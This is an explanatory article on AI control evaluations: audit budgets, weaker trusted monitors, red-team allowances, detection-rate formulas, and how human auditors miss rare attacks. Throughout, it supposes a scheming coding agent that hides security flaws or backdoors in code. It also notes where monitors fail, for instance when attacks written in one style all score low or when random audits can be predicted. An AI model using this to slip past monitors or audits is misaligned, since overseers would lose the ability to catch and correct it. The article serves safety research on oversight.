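# Budgets and red-team allowances in AI control evaluations

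## What does a control evaluation measure, and what does it fix in advance?

An AI control evaluation tests whether safeguards prevent harm from an AI model that is working against them. Testers assume that the model is hostile, rather than trying to find out whether it is, and measure how much harm it can still cause. *Empirical Investigations Into AI Monitoring and Red Teaming*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines control evaluations as exercises that provide evidence that models could not cause catastrophic harm even if they were scheming. Scheming here means pursuing goals that the developers did not intend while hiding this from them. A scheming model has reason to behave well when it suspects a test, so good behaviour under ordinary testing is weak evidence that a model is not scheming.

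### The set-up

Programmers at a software company might hand tasks to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself. The agent submits each finished task as a pull request, a proposed change that somebody can read before it enters the company's code. Most of these changes fix a bug or add a feature, but a hostile agent could hide a security flaw in one of them.

The agent is the untrusted model, a capable model whose work people check because it might be misaligned, meaning it might have goals its developers would reject. Another model, the trusted monitor, reads each change and scores how suspicious it is. The monitor is usually weaker than the agent, and the company judges it unlikely to scheme. A person then audits the most suspicious changes, checking each one closely. If the auditor finds something harmful, they reject the change, and the company may then withdraw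 the agent.

People split into two teams for the test. The blue team design the safeguards, including the rule for choosing what to audit and the response when an attack is found. The red team play the misaligned model. They let the agent work honestly on most tasks and supply the hostile behaviour on the rest, for instance by instructing the agent to plant a flaw. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes an early toy version in its textbook. It used programming problems, with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the untrusted model and the weaker GPT-3.5 as the trusted one. GPT-4 also stood in for the human checker. The red team replaced the untrusted model and tried to get malicious code past the other models.

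A control evaluation counts the harmful acts that are caught and those that succeed undetected. Suppose the red team submits 200 harmful changes and the checking catches 140 of them. The detection rate, which is the share of harmful acts caught, is 70%. Of the 60 changes that slip through, 20 fail on their own because the planted flaw does nothing. The other 40 are undetected successes, meaning harmful acts that achieve their aim without being caught. The rate of undetected success is therefore 20%, not the 30% that a reader might infer from the detection rate alone.

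### What the teams settle beforehand

Before a control evaluation begins, testers decide how much of the model's work people may audit, which model does the monitoring, and what the red team may know, use or try. For practical reasons, they usually allow a small, fixed amount of auditing, choose a monitor weaker than the model it watches, and give the red team generous allowances.

The audit budget is the share of work that people may audit. Testers often set it as the share of honest work that the monitor may flag. To do this, the blue team runs the monitor over a batch of honest changes, finds the score that only, say, 2% of them exceed, and then sends every later change with a higher score to an auditor. It makes sense to base the budget on honest work because nearly all work in normal operation is honest, so false alarms take up most of the auditors' time.

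That time is scarce, and coding agents have made it scarcer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company from January 2024 to April 2026, through a campaign to double its engineers' output with AI. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the pool of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The company was unusually keen on AI and did not cap spending on the tools, so its figures are probably towards the high end. The study also found no sudden rise in changes that had to be undone, but that is a coarse measure, and a well-hidden flaw would not affect it.

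This pressure affects more than one firm. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. It also found more code, and fewer human review comments per line, in leading open-source AI projects. The paper proposes that an independent party sample contributions and test how well the people responsible understand them. These audits test people rather than code, but they rely on sampling for the same reason an audit budget does, which is that nobody can examine everything. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but its results did not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of high volume. The results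 are correlations, and the interviews suggest that high volume may be what leads teams to adopt AI review.

The monitor is weaker for a different reason, which is that the company isn't sure it can trust its strongest model. A second copy of the agent would review the agent's code more expertly than an older model could, but any reason to suspect one copy applies equally to the other. An older or smaller model is easier to trust, chiefly because it is less able to plan and sustain a deception, but it may also miss problems in the code.

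Control evaluations give the red team generous affordances, which are things it may know, use or try. For example, the red team may receive a description of the safeguards or practise against the monitor before the attempts that count. The red team has limited skill and only a few weeks or months, while the schemer it stands in for may be a later model that is better at this work. Extra knowledge helps make up for the missing skill. Testers call such a choice a conservative assumption, meaning one chosen so that any error makes the safeguards look worse than they are.

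The teams also have to define harm, and results are hard to reuse under a different definition. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a robotics firm that wants a coding agent to write software for machines that share a workspace with people. They tried to reuse Google DeepMind's safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) about scheming in its own internal deployments. That safety case concerned severe harm, which Barrett and colleagues took to mean losses above $1 billion. The imaginary firm wanted to keep losses from faulty AI-written code below $10 million, a hundredth of that amount.

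### A conditional probability

The 20% in the worked example is the chance of undetected success given that the model attacks. It is also tied to the budget, the monitor and the affordances of that particular test. In symbols, with the settings after the semicolon:

P(undetected success | attack; budget, monitor, affordances)

If the company doubles the budget or swaps the monitor, the old figure no longer describes its safeguards. And the figure contains no information about whether the model would attack at all. For the overall chance of an undetected success, someone has to supply that separately:

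P(undetected success) = P(attack) × P(undetected success | attack)

How often the agent attacks can matter more than the measured share of attacks that succeed undetected. Suppose the agent submits 1,000 changes a week, one in 10,000 is an attack, and 20% of attacks succeed undetected. The company can then expect roughly one undetected success a year. If one change in 10 million is an attack and the success rate is still 20%, it can expect roughly one in a thousand years. The company can't learn the attack rate from any amount of red-teaming, because the red team attacks on request.

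Security engineers have long worked with the same division. Jaeger's *Engineered Surety Using the Risk Equation (EnSURE)* describes an approach from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States that writes risk as R = Pa(1 − Pe)C, where Pa is the likelihood of attack, Pe the effectiveness of the protection and C the consequence. A control evaluation estimates the middle term, (1 − Pe). Analysts who cannot estimate Pa often set it to one and call the result conditional risk. They have good reason to be wary of inferring Pa from a low attack rate. A site may suffer few attacks because it has good guards, in which case the low rate doesn't justify dismissing them. A model that attacks only when it predicts success would raise the same difficulty.

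Research on scheming also separates the two questions. *SchemeArena* (2026) distinguishes the conditions under which an agent schemes on its own from the factors that let it succeed when experimenters guide it. A control evaluation falls under the second. The agents the paper covers, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are well behind the models of late 2026, so its design will stay useful longer than the rates it reports.

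Even the conditional figure describes only how oversight performs in a test. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI developers instruct a system to subvert their research, by sabotaging experiments or inserting backdoors, and report the percentage of these actions that their oversight catches, overall and for each category of task. The paper cautions that a controlled experiment does not quite measure the oversight a company achieves in practice. It also rates the proposal's feasibility as low to moderate, because the company would need a sealed-off copy of its real working environment.

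How to interpret the 20% also depends on what the company does after it discovers an attack. Suppose the agent makes ten independent attacks, each with the chances given above. If the company only throws out each bad change it finds, the chance of at least one undetected success is about 89%. If it does the same checking but withdraws the agent at the first discovery, the chance is about 22%, because the agent will usually get caught before it succeeds.

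### Why usefulness stands beside safety

Safety is easy to achieve if usefulness doesn't matter. A company could audit every change and catch nearly everything its auditors were able to recognise, or it could switch the agent off, which would be safer still. In either case, it would get little benefit from the agent. With 1,000 changes a week and an hour for each audit, checking everything takes 1,000 hours, the full working week of 25 people. An audit budget of 2% takes 20 hours, half of one person's week.

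Testers therefore report how much useful work survives the safeguards as well as how much harm gets through. They may measure usefulness as the share of honest tasks the system completes correctly, and report the cost of monitoring and auditing alongside it. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (Lim, 2026) treats oversight as a cost of running AI and notes that restricting what a system may do can make it both safer and less useful. Fixing the audit budget in advance keeps comparisons fair. If one blue team may audit 2% of the work and another 20%, the second will probably let less harm through even if its monitor is worse, and a reader who saw only the safety figures would wrongly credit the monitor for the effect of the extra auditing.

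A low rate of undetected success is therefore no great achievement if the agent does little useful work. The same rate would be a much stronger result if the audit budget were small and the agent still did nearly all it could do unsupervised. The choice among the trade-offs between these two cases depends on how bad the harm would be. A firm whose code steers robots around people should be willing to spend more on auditing than one whose code arranges a web page.

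### How a setting can mislead

A setting can overstate the attacker's advantage. The red team may know things about the monitor that no deployed model could learn, or the test may allow less auditing than the company does. The safeguards then look worse than they are. Testers generally prefer this error to understating the attacker's advantage, but it may lead the company to use auditors' time unnecessarily or give up a useful system that it could have run safely.

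A setting can also understate the attacker, which makes the safeguards look better than they are. The red team may have too little time or skill to find the attack that a better schemer would find, or the test may count every flaw shown to human auditors as caught. The company discovers the mistake only after an attack succeeds, and may not discover it even then.

One test can contain both errors. A company with the review habits that He and colleagues recorded might run a control evaluation with an audit budget of 2% and score every audit as a perfect check. The budget looks strict, since people at the company give some review to 68% of changes. The assumption of perfect audits is too generous, since they comment on only about 21%. The budget makes the attacker look stronger than it would be, while the perfect auditor makes it look weaker. Readers can't tell from the test's single final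 percentage which error is larger.

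## How does the detection rate change with the audit budget?

Auditors catch more attacks with a larger budget, but how many more depends on how the company picks the work to audit. If it picks at random, the detection rate equals the budget, so auditors who check 5% of changes catch 5% of the harmful ones. If it uses a monitor's scores to pick, auditing the same 5% may catch 90% of attacks or only a few more than random picking would. These rates assume that auditors recognise every harmful change they check, which real auditors don't always do.

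### Random audits

Some harm takes one act and some takes many. Suppose an attacker needs k separate harmful changes to reach its aim, and auditors check each change with probability b. One harmful change escapes with probability 1 − b, and all k escape with probability (1 − b)^k. The chance that auditors catch at least one is therefore

P(at least one caught) = 1 − (1 − b)^k

With b = 5%, an attacker that needs only one change gets it through 95% of the time. An attacker that needs 14 has slightly worse than even odds of getting them all through, since 0.95^14 is about 0.49. With b = 0.2%, the odds are even at about 346 changes. The number of changes that gives even odds is roughly 0.7 divided by the budget, so a company that cuts its budget by a factor of 25 lets the attacker make about 25 times as many changes at the same risk of being caught.

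Random audits are therefore good at finding harm spread over many acts but poor at finding harm that takes only a few. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about spot checks of private datasets. Auditors who check 10% of the items have a more than 99% chance of picking at least one bad item if there are fifty, but only a 10% chance if there is one.

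Catching one harmful change stops the remaining attacks only if the company then withdraws the agent. If the company only rejects the change it caught, 95% of the harmful changes still go through at an audit budget of 5%, however many there are.

The formula also assumes that the attacker has no influence over the draw. Karamuk and colleagues calculate what happens when a dataset's owner can influence it. With ten bad items among 1,000, a 10% sample misses all ten about 35% of the time. An owner who can secretly draw five samples and show only the best-looking one escapes detection 88% of the time. A company that audits an AI agent at random should ensure that the agent can neither predict nor repeat the draw.

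When auditors miss some of what they check, the effective budget shrinks in proportion. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) shows this for inspections meant to find nuclear warheads in space. As long as the inspected share is small, the detection rate depends only on that share multiplied by the chance that an inspection recognizes a warhead.

### From a target to a budget

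Nuclear inspectors use the same mathematics in reverse. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the IAEA, first decide how likely they want to be to notice missing material, and then work out how many items to check. The agency's safeguards glossary gives the rule

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

- n is the number of items to check.
- N is the number of items in the group, for instance all the containers in one store.
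- β is the chance of missing the theft that the inspectors are prepared to accept, so their target for detection is 1 − β.
- D is the smallest number of items that a thief would have to tamper with to obtain a worrying amount of material. Inspectors divide that amount by the average amount in one item and round up.

If inspectors check a random share n/N of the items, they miss all D tampered items with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this random-audit formula equal to β and solving for n gives the rule.

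A technical manual from the IAEA (1982) applies it to a plant that makes uranium fuel. One group contains 12,000 items of 20 kg each, and the inspectors want to detect the loss of 1,500 kg, or 75 items' worth. To keep the chance of missing it to 5%, they have to check 470 items, or 3.9% of the group. In a second example, a group contains 360 items with 0.375 kg of plutonium in each, and the inspectors want to detect the loss of 8 kg, or about 21 items' worth. They need only 48 checks, but these make up 13% of the group. The share is larger because the thief needs to tamper with fewer items.

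The rule gives slightly more checks than are needed. Inspectors never draw the same item twice, so when they miss one tampered item, they are slightly more likely to draw the others. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that an exact calculation saves at most three checks in any case relevant to safeguards.

A software company could apply the rule to a batch of 1,000 changes. For a 95% chance of catching an attack that takes ten changes, it has to audit 259 changes in the batch. If the attack takes a single change, it has to audit 950. D is hard to choose for code. Inspectors can calculate how many containers hold 1,500 kg of uranium, but nobody has a comparable figure for how many code changes it takes to cause a given loss, and one may be enough. A cautious company would set D to one, and would then have to audit nearly everything.

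### Audits guided by a monitor's score

A monitor helps by directing audits towards the work that is most likely to be harmful. How much it helps depends on its sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), which is the difference between the average scores for harmful and honest work, measured in standard deviations. For example, if a monitor gives honest work an average suspicion score of 30 and harmful work an average of 50, and both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 10, its d′ is 2. A monitor with a d′ of zero scores both kinds of work alike, so using it to choose what to audit is no better than picking at random.

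The simplest model treats both sets of scores as normal distributions (bell curves) with equal variance. Rescaling the scores gives honest work an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and harmful work an average of d′. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share back into the matching value of x.

The company chooses a cut-off t so that a share b of honest work scores above it. This means 1 − Φ(t) = b, and because the curve is symmetrical, t = −Φ⁻¹(b). A harmful change goes to an auditor if it also scores above t. Its scores centre on d′ rather than 0, so this happens with probability 1 − Φ(t − d′), which equals Φ(d′ − t). Putting in the value of t gives

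detection rate = Φ(d′ + Φ⁻¹(b))

For a budget of 5%, Φ⁻¹(b) is −1.645, so the cut-off in the example is 1.645 standard deviations above the honest average, at a score of about 46. The average harmful change scores 50, so most harmful changes exceed the cut-off. The formula gives a detection rate of Φ(0.355), or 64%.

| Audit budget (share of honest work flagged) | Random audits (d′ = 0) | d′ = 1 | d′ = 2 | d′ = 3 |
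|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 14% | 46% |
| 1% | 1% | 9% | 37% | 75% |
| 5% | 5% | 26% | 64% | 91% |
| 10% | 10% | 39% | 76% | 96% |

Improving the monitor can raise the detection rate as much as a large increase in the budget. With a budget of 1%, raising d′ from 2 to 3 doubles the detection rate to 75%. To reach 75% with the original monitor, the company would have to raise its budget to just over 9%.

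An organisation that can't improve its checker can still catch more errors by accepting more false alarms. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation whose reviewers have lost their skills through relying on an automated checker, which then fails. The reviewers detect 21.5% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 50.6% with a rate of 20%. Their sensitivity is the same in both cases, with a d′ of about 0.86. These figures come from a model rather than from real reviewers, but they illustrate that making up for poor sensitivity takes a lot of extra work, since the organisation has to investigate four times as many false alarms to catch a little over twice as many errors. In control evaluations, *Simulated Control Evaluations* (Olmo, Zhang and Tracy, 2026) found that measured safety rose with the audit budget.

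### Where extra budget helps most

The first audits always catch the most attacks per audit. With d′ = 2, auditing the most suspicious 0.1% of work catches 14% of attacks. Raising the budget from 5% to 10% takes fifty times as many audits as that first 0.1%, but raises the detection rate by only about 12 percentage points.

By contrast, a proportional increase in the audit budget, such as doubling the audit team, raises the detection rate most when the budget is in the middle of the range. With d′ = 2, doubling a budget of 0.1% adds about 5 percentage points to the detection rate. Doubling 1% adds about 11 points, doubling 5% adds about 12, and doubling 40% adds only about 4.

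The shape of the bell curve explains this. When the budget is tiny, the cut-off is so high that only the most obvious attacks exceed it, and lowering it slightly catches few more. As the cut-off moves through the middle of the harmful scores, where most attacks lie, each step catches many more. Eventually only the most innocent-looking attacks remain, and the company has to audit a lot of honest work to reach them. For a similar reason, raising the budget from 1% to 5% adds about 27 percentage points to the detection rate when d′ is 2, but only about 16 or 17 when d′ is 1 or 3.

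The audit budget also affects how much a better monitor raises the detection rate. With a 0.1% budget, raising d′ from 1 to 2 adds 12 percentage points, and raising it from 2 to 3 adds more than 30. With a 10% budget, the first improvement adds about 37 points and the second about 19. Gan and Gan similarly find in their model that when the organisation tolerates fewer than about 2.3% false alarms, additional evidence has increasing returns over a range where detection is below one half. A company with very few auditors may therefore see little benefit from a first modest improvement to its monitor and a large benefit from the next.

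If the harm takes several acts, the company gets several chances to catch it. With d′ = 2 and a budget of 1%, auditors have a 90% chance of catching at least one of five attacks if the attacks' scores are independent, compared with about 5% for random audits. But the scores are unlikely to be independent. If the monitor gives one change a low score because of how the agent wrote it, it will probably give low scores to four more in the same style. The true figure will therefore be between 37%, the chance of catching a single attack, and 90%. Random audits don't have this problem because they select changes regardless of how they are written.

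### When the normal model fails

The formula is least reliable at small budgets, where the cut-off depends on the most extreme scores. With a budget of 0.1%, it depends on the most suspicious-looking one in a thousand honest changes. Some honest changes are unusual, such as those that reset passwords or delete old records, and a bell curve fitted to ordinary changes won't predict how many of these there are.

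A few honest changes that look like attacks can use up much of the budget. Suppose d′ is 2, but 1% of honest changes receive scores just like those of attacks. With a budget of 5%, the detection rate falls only from 64% to 62%. With a budget of 0.1%, the company has to raise its cut-off to stay within it, and the detection rate falls from 14% to 7%.

The model can also underestimate the detection rate. If harmful scores have the same average as before but are one and a half times as spread out as honest ones, more attacks get scores at the very top of the scale. The detection rate at a 0.1% budget is then 23%, compared with the model's 14%. At a 5% budget it is 59%, slightly below the model's 64%. A tester who measures detection at 5% and uses the formula to estimate it at 0.1% could therefore get a figure that is too high or too low.

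It is safer to measure the detection rate at the budget the company will use, but small budgets need a lot of data. The cut-off for a 0.1% budget depends on about ten changes if the sample has 10,000 honest changes, but on only one if it has 1,000, and replacing that one could move the cut-off a long way. Coarse scores are another problem. If a monitor gives whole-number scores from 0 to 10 and 3% of honest changes get a 10, no cut-off produces a budget of 1%. Auditors would have to choose at random among the changes that scored 10, which wastes some of the information the monitor could provide.

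### A share of the work or a number of audits

The labour needed for a 1% audit budget depends on how much there is to audit. A firm with 1,000 changes a week would do ten audits, while a company whose agents complete ten million runs would do 100,000. At 15 minutes each, those 100,000 audits would take 25,000 hours, or about 12.5 working years for one person. If the company can do only 1,000 audits, its budget is 0.01%, and with d′ = 2 the formula gives a detection rate of about 4%.

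If the company audits a fixed share of the work, the detection rate holds steady and the number of audits rises with volume. If it fixes the number of audits instead, the share audited falls as volume grows, which lowers the detection rate. At the company that He and colleagues followed, the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. If each reviewer had kept doing the same number of audits, a budget that began at 5% would have dropped to about 2.4%. With d′ = 2, this would reduce the detection rate from 64% to about 51%, even though no one had decided to weaken the safeguards.

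The detection rate depends on the number of audits rather than the share of work audited only when the harm grows along with the work. *Software Safety Demonstration and Idemnification* (2015) gives the chance of finding at least one fault as 1 − (1 − ρ)^N, where ρ is the share of faulty items and N is now the number of items sampled. When 10% of items are faulty, 20 random samples have a roughly 90% chance of including a faulty one, whether the population has a thousand items or ten million. An agent that sabotages a tenth of everything it does is therefore easy to catch at any scale. But if it attacks only once in ten million runs, 20 random audits have almost no chance of finding the attack.

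Testers should also state whether the budget is a percentage of runs or of actions, since a monitor may score either. If a monitor flags 1% of honest actions and each run contains 100 actions, about 63% of honest runs will contain at least one flag, assuming the flags are independent. If auditors have to read the whole run to judge a flagged action, they will have to read most of the agent's work even with a budget of 1% of actions.

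When the number of audits is very small, the detection rate also depends on how the sample is drawn. Karamuk and colleagues give the example of 100 items, half of them bad, and a sampling rate of 1%. If auditors draw exactly one item, they have a 50% chance of picking a bad one. If they decide separately whether to audit each item, with a 1% chance each time, their chance of picking at least one bad item is 39.5%, mainly because they often end up auditing nothing.

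### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even a good monitor mostly sends auditors honest work, because there is so much more of it. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged change is really an attack. If a is the share of all changes that are attacks, r is the detection rate and b is the audit budget, then

P(attack | flagged) = a × r / (a × r + (1 − a) × b)

Suppose one change in 10,000 is an attack, the audit budget is 1% of changes and d′ is 2, so the detection rate r is 37%. About 0.37% of audited changes, or one in 270, are then real attacks. A flagged change is 37 times as likely to be an attack as a change picked at random, but it is still almost certainly honest because attacks are so rare. At 1,000 changes a week, the auditors do ten audits a week and catch an attack about once every six months.

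A larger budget catches more attacks but makes each audit less likely to find one. With one attack in 10,000 changes and d′ = 2, about one audit in 74 finds an attack at a budget of 0.1%, compared with about one in 780 at 5%. The extra audits go to changes that look less suspicious, where attacks are mixed in with many honest changes with similar scores.

If the red team in a control evaluation submits 200 attacks alongside 1,000 honest changes, the same monitor at the same 1% budget flags about 74 attacks and ten honest changes. Nearly nine in ten flagged changes are then attacks, compared with fewer than one in 200 in the deployment just described. This share depends on how often the model attacks, so it cannot carry over from the test to deployment, although the detection rate and the false-alarm rate can if the work and the attacks are similar.

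### When more auditing means less review

In some systems, a larger audit budget can reduce the total amount of human work. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, studied payment systems in which a model gives each transaction a fraud score, and the system approves the transaction automatically, blocks it or sends it to a human analyst. Under Deng's scheme, the system may automatically approve transactions in a range of scores only if random audits of past transactions provide enough evidence that fraud in that range stays below a set limit. Analysts review everything else and also carry out the audits.

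Deng compared four audit rates on one dataset of online payments, with a limit of 2% fraud and a three-day wait for audit results. Total workload was lowest at the 10% audit rate.

| Audit rate | Transactions needing human review, including audits |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

At a 5% audit rate, the audits produce too little evidence, so the system has to leave more transactions to the analysts. The totals imply that about 23% of transactions go to manual review and that audits of automated decisions add another 4%. At 10%, manual review falls to about 15% and audits rise to about 9%, so manual review falls by more than audits rise. At 20%, manual review falls only to about 12%, while audits rise to almost 18%. By then the system already has most of the evidence it needs, and further audits mainly add work.

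The best rate varies by dataset. When results arrived without delay, two other datasets had their lowest workload at 20%. Deng also had to simulate the audits and the delays, because the public datasets don't include real audit assignments or analysts' decisions. The study is therefore good evidence that the workload can fall before it rises, but weak evidence that 10% is the best rate elsewhere.

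An AI company would see the same effect only if its audits allowed it to stop reviewing other work. In a typical control evaluation they don't, because unflagged changes go through without review whatever the auditors find, so each additional audit only adds work. The evidence is also much harder to collect when attacks are rare. About 3.7% of the transactions in Deng's main test were fraudulent, so a few thousand audits could show whether a range of scores was safe enough. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one change in 10,000 is an attack, a company would need about 30,000 random audits that find no attacks, which would take one person nearly four working years at 15 minutes per audit.

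## How reliable is the audit itself?

Control evaluations usually count an attack as caught as soon as it reaches an auditor. Gan and Gan find this assumption in the control protocols that Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues published in 2024, where a trusted model picks which outputs to check and an audit always reveals a successful attack. The assumption lets testers run thousands of trials without paying anyone to read code, but it favours the defender because real auditors miss some attacks.

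To correct for this, testers need to know what share of flagged attacks the auditors recognise:

effective detection rate = P(flagged) × P(recognised | flagged)

A monitor with a d′ of 2 and an audit budget of 5% flags 64% of attacks. If auditors recognise 75% of the attacks they check, the company catches 48% of attacks (0.64 × 0.75), and the share that escapes rises from 36% to 52%. The company would need a budget of about 17% to catch 64% again, and no budget could raise the detection rate above 75%.

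Testers should measure the recognition rate on attacks that the monitor has flagged. These are probably more obvious than the average attack, so auditors may recognize them more often than they would a random sample. If so, testers who measure recognition on all attacks and multiply it by the share flagged would be too pessimistic.

Perfect auditors also never reject honest work. Suppose the company audits 50 of its 1,000 weekly changes, nearly all of the 50 are honest, and auditors wrongly condemn 5% of the honest ones. That makes two or three false alarms a week. This does little harm if the company only discards the condemned changes. If it withdraws the agent the first time auditors condemn a change, it will probably lose an honest agent within a week. To avoid this, it would need a second opinion before acting, but the second reviewer might clear some real attacks.

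### How human skill and automated checks combine

Gan and Gan replace the perfect auditor with one whose accuracy depends on practice. In their model, reviewers draw on what any untrained person would notice, on their own trained skill and on an automated checker, such as a program that analyses code. If these sources are independent, their contributions add up in units of d′²:

d′² = untrained baseline + trained skill + automated checker

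The squares of the d′ values add, rather than the values themselves, because random errors in independent sources partly cancel out. In one of their examples, reviewers working alone have a d′ of 1.645 and the checker alone has a d′ of 2.5. Their combined d′ is √(2.71 + 6.25), or about 2.99, well below the 4.1 that simple addition would give. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the reviewers detect 50% of errors alone and 91.1% with the checker.

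The organisation in the model chooses how much practice and training to pay for. It weighs the cost against the harm from missed errors, and it bears all of that harm itself. Gan and Gan simulate three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker. The checker works for a long time and then fails.

| Automated checker | d′² from the checker | d′² from trained skill | Errors detected while the checker works | Errors detected when it first fails | Ten periods later |
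|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strongest checker misses the fewest errors while the checker works and the most when it fails. When the checker catches nearly everything, extra human skill prevents few additional misses, so the organisation stops paying for routine practice and its reviewers' skill fades. Over the long run, it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker, but during interruptions it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%.

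These figures come from a model whose parameters Gan and Gan chose for illustration, including a loss of 15% of skill per period and a 3% chance that a working checker fails in the next one. The simulation shows how better tools could weaken the people behind them, but gives no reason to expect a fall to 21.5% in particular. They also assumed that errors are accidental and that the organisation knows when its checker has failed.

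Retraining after a failure takes time. If reviewers lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, they need to start with about 37% more skill than the minimum to stay above it throughout. High detection targets also require much more skill. Reviewers in the middle organisation would need 6.3 times the trained skill they have to detect 99% of errors without the checker.

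The real-world evidence for fading skill is suggestive. Gan and Gan cite a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of colonoscopies at several centres that introduced AI assistance. After the introduction, the share of colonoscopies done without AI in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Because the study was observational, it can't separate a loss of skill from changes in effort or in the mix of patients. In another study they cite, of 126 airline pilots, recent flying practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did. This is consistent with fading skill, but it doesn't show that automation caused anyone's skill to decline.

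In a control evaluation, safeguards can therefore get worse while the monitor and the audit budget stay the same. Gan and Gan suggest measuring this with the attacks that red teams already produce, by scoring auditors on the flagged work and repeating the test over time. Small tests give imprecise estimates. With 100 harmful and 100 honest items, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25 for reviewers like those in the middle organisation. Two standard errors either way would put their unaided detection rate between about 31% and 69%. The test also covers only the kinds of harm that the red team included.

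### Rare targets are easier to miss

Auditors may also do worse in deployment than in a test because attacks are much rarer in deployment. Psychologists have studied this problem in visual search, where people look for a target in a picture. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

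Later experiments found the same effect with letters, baggage scans, mammograms, skin lesions and road hazards. Training doesn't remove it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and US airport screeners. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that when targets appear in 10% of pictures or fewer, untrained people can miss 40% or more of them.

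Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. A common explanation is that people who rarely find anything learn to stop looking too soon. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking evidence that radiologists never looked directly at the area around more than a third of the cancers they missed. But *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* disputes this explanation in the case of moving displays. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compares 60 people's searches when targets appeared in 10% and 50% of displays, and attributes most of the misses to wandering attention.

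The cause affects which remedies are worth trying, and several obvious ones have failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was mixing in bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done. It also raised false alarms, so people may have become more willing to report a target rather than better at seeing one. Other researchers have since reported some success with probe trials, and with motivation and false feedback.

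None of these experiments had people read code. Spending 15 minutes tracing what a change does is a different task from scanning a picture, and auditors may be less prone to the effect. But attacks could be about as common in audits as cancer is in screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cases of breast cancer per 1,000 women screened in North America. Auditors met about 3.7 attacks per 1,000 audits in the earlier example, where one change in 10,000 was an attack. Code also stays on the screen until the reader moves on, as a mammogram does, whereas the signals in older studies of vigilance were brief.

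AISI also worries that auditors in control protocols may struggle to stay attentive if nearly all the work they see is fine. Its research agenda adds that auditors of automated AI research may often be unfamiliar with the code they review, and that some of the work may contain sensitive information they aren't allowed to see. These are concerns rather than findings, and AISI calls for trials with human auditors to measure them.

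A control evaluation that did use human auditors could easily miss the effect of rarity. In the earlier example of a red-team test, nearly nine in ten flagged changes were attacks, so auditors would soon learn to expect one. Suppose, for illustration, that they miss 7% of attacks in the test and 30% in deployment, as in the visual-search experiment. If 64% of attacks are flagged, auditors would catch about 60% of all attacks in the test and 45% in deployment.

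Testing auditors at realistic attack rates takes a long time. To show them 100 attacks at a rate of one per 270 audits, testers would need 27,000 audits. At 15 minutes each, that is 6,750 hours, or more than three years of one person's work. Testers could compromise by making one audited change in 20 an attack, which would take 500 hours. A company could also plant harmless test attacks in its auditors' everyday work. Auditors would then see attacks more often, and the company could regularly measure how well they recognize them, though false alarms would probably increase.

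### What fallible reviewers do to the workload

When reviewers make mistakes, an organisation needs more review to reach the same standard. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, calculated how much more for AI agents that answer questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each agent states how confident it is. The organisation accepts answers above a chosen confidence level and sends the rest to a human:

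reliability = (share accepted × agent's success on accepted cases) + (share reviewed × reviewer's success)

Suppose the agent is right on 80% of the cases the organisation accepts, and the target is 82%. If reviewers are always right, they need to take 10% of cases. If they are right 90% of the time, they need to take 20%, and at 85% they need to take 40%, because each review adds less when the reviewer is only slightly better than the agent.

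Chatrath and colleagues ran this analysis for 16 agents and 31 reliability targets, making 496 combinations. They chose the confidence levels on half of 750 cases and tested them on the other half.

| Assumed reviewer success | Average share of cases sent to a human | Highest target met with some cases left to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76.3% | 77.5% |
| 85% | 65.1% | 80.5% |
| 90% | 53.0% | at least 85% |
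| 95% | 44.6% | at least 85% |
| 100% | 38.9% | at least 85% |

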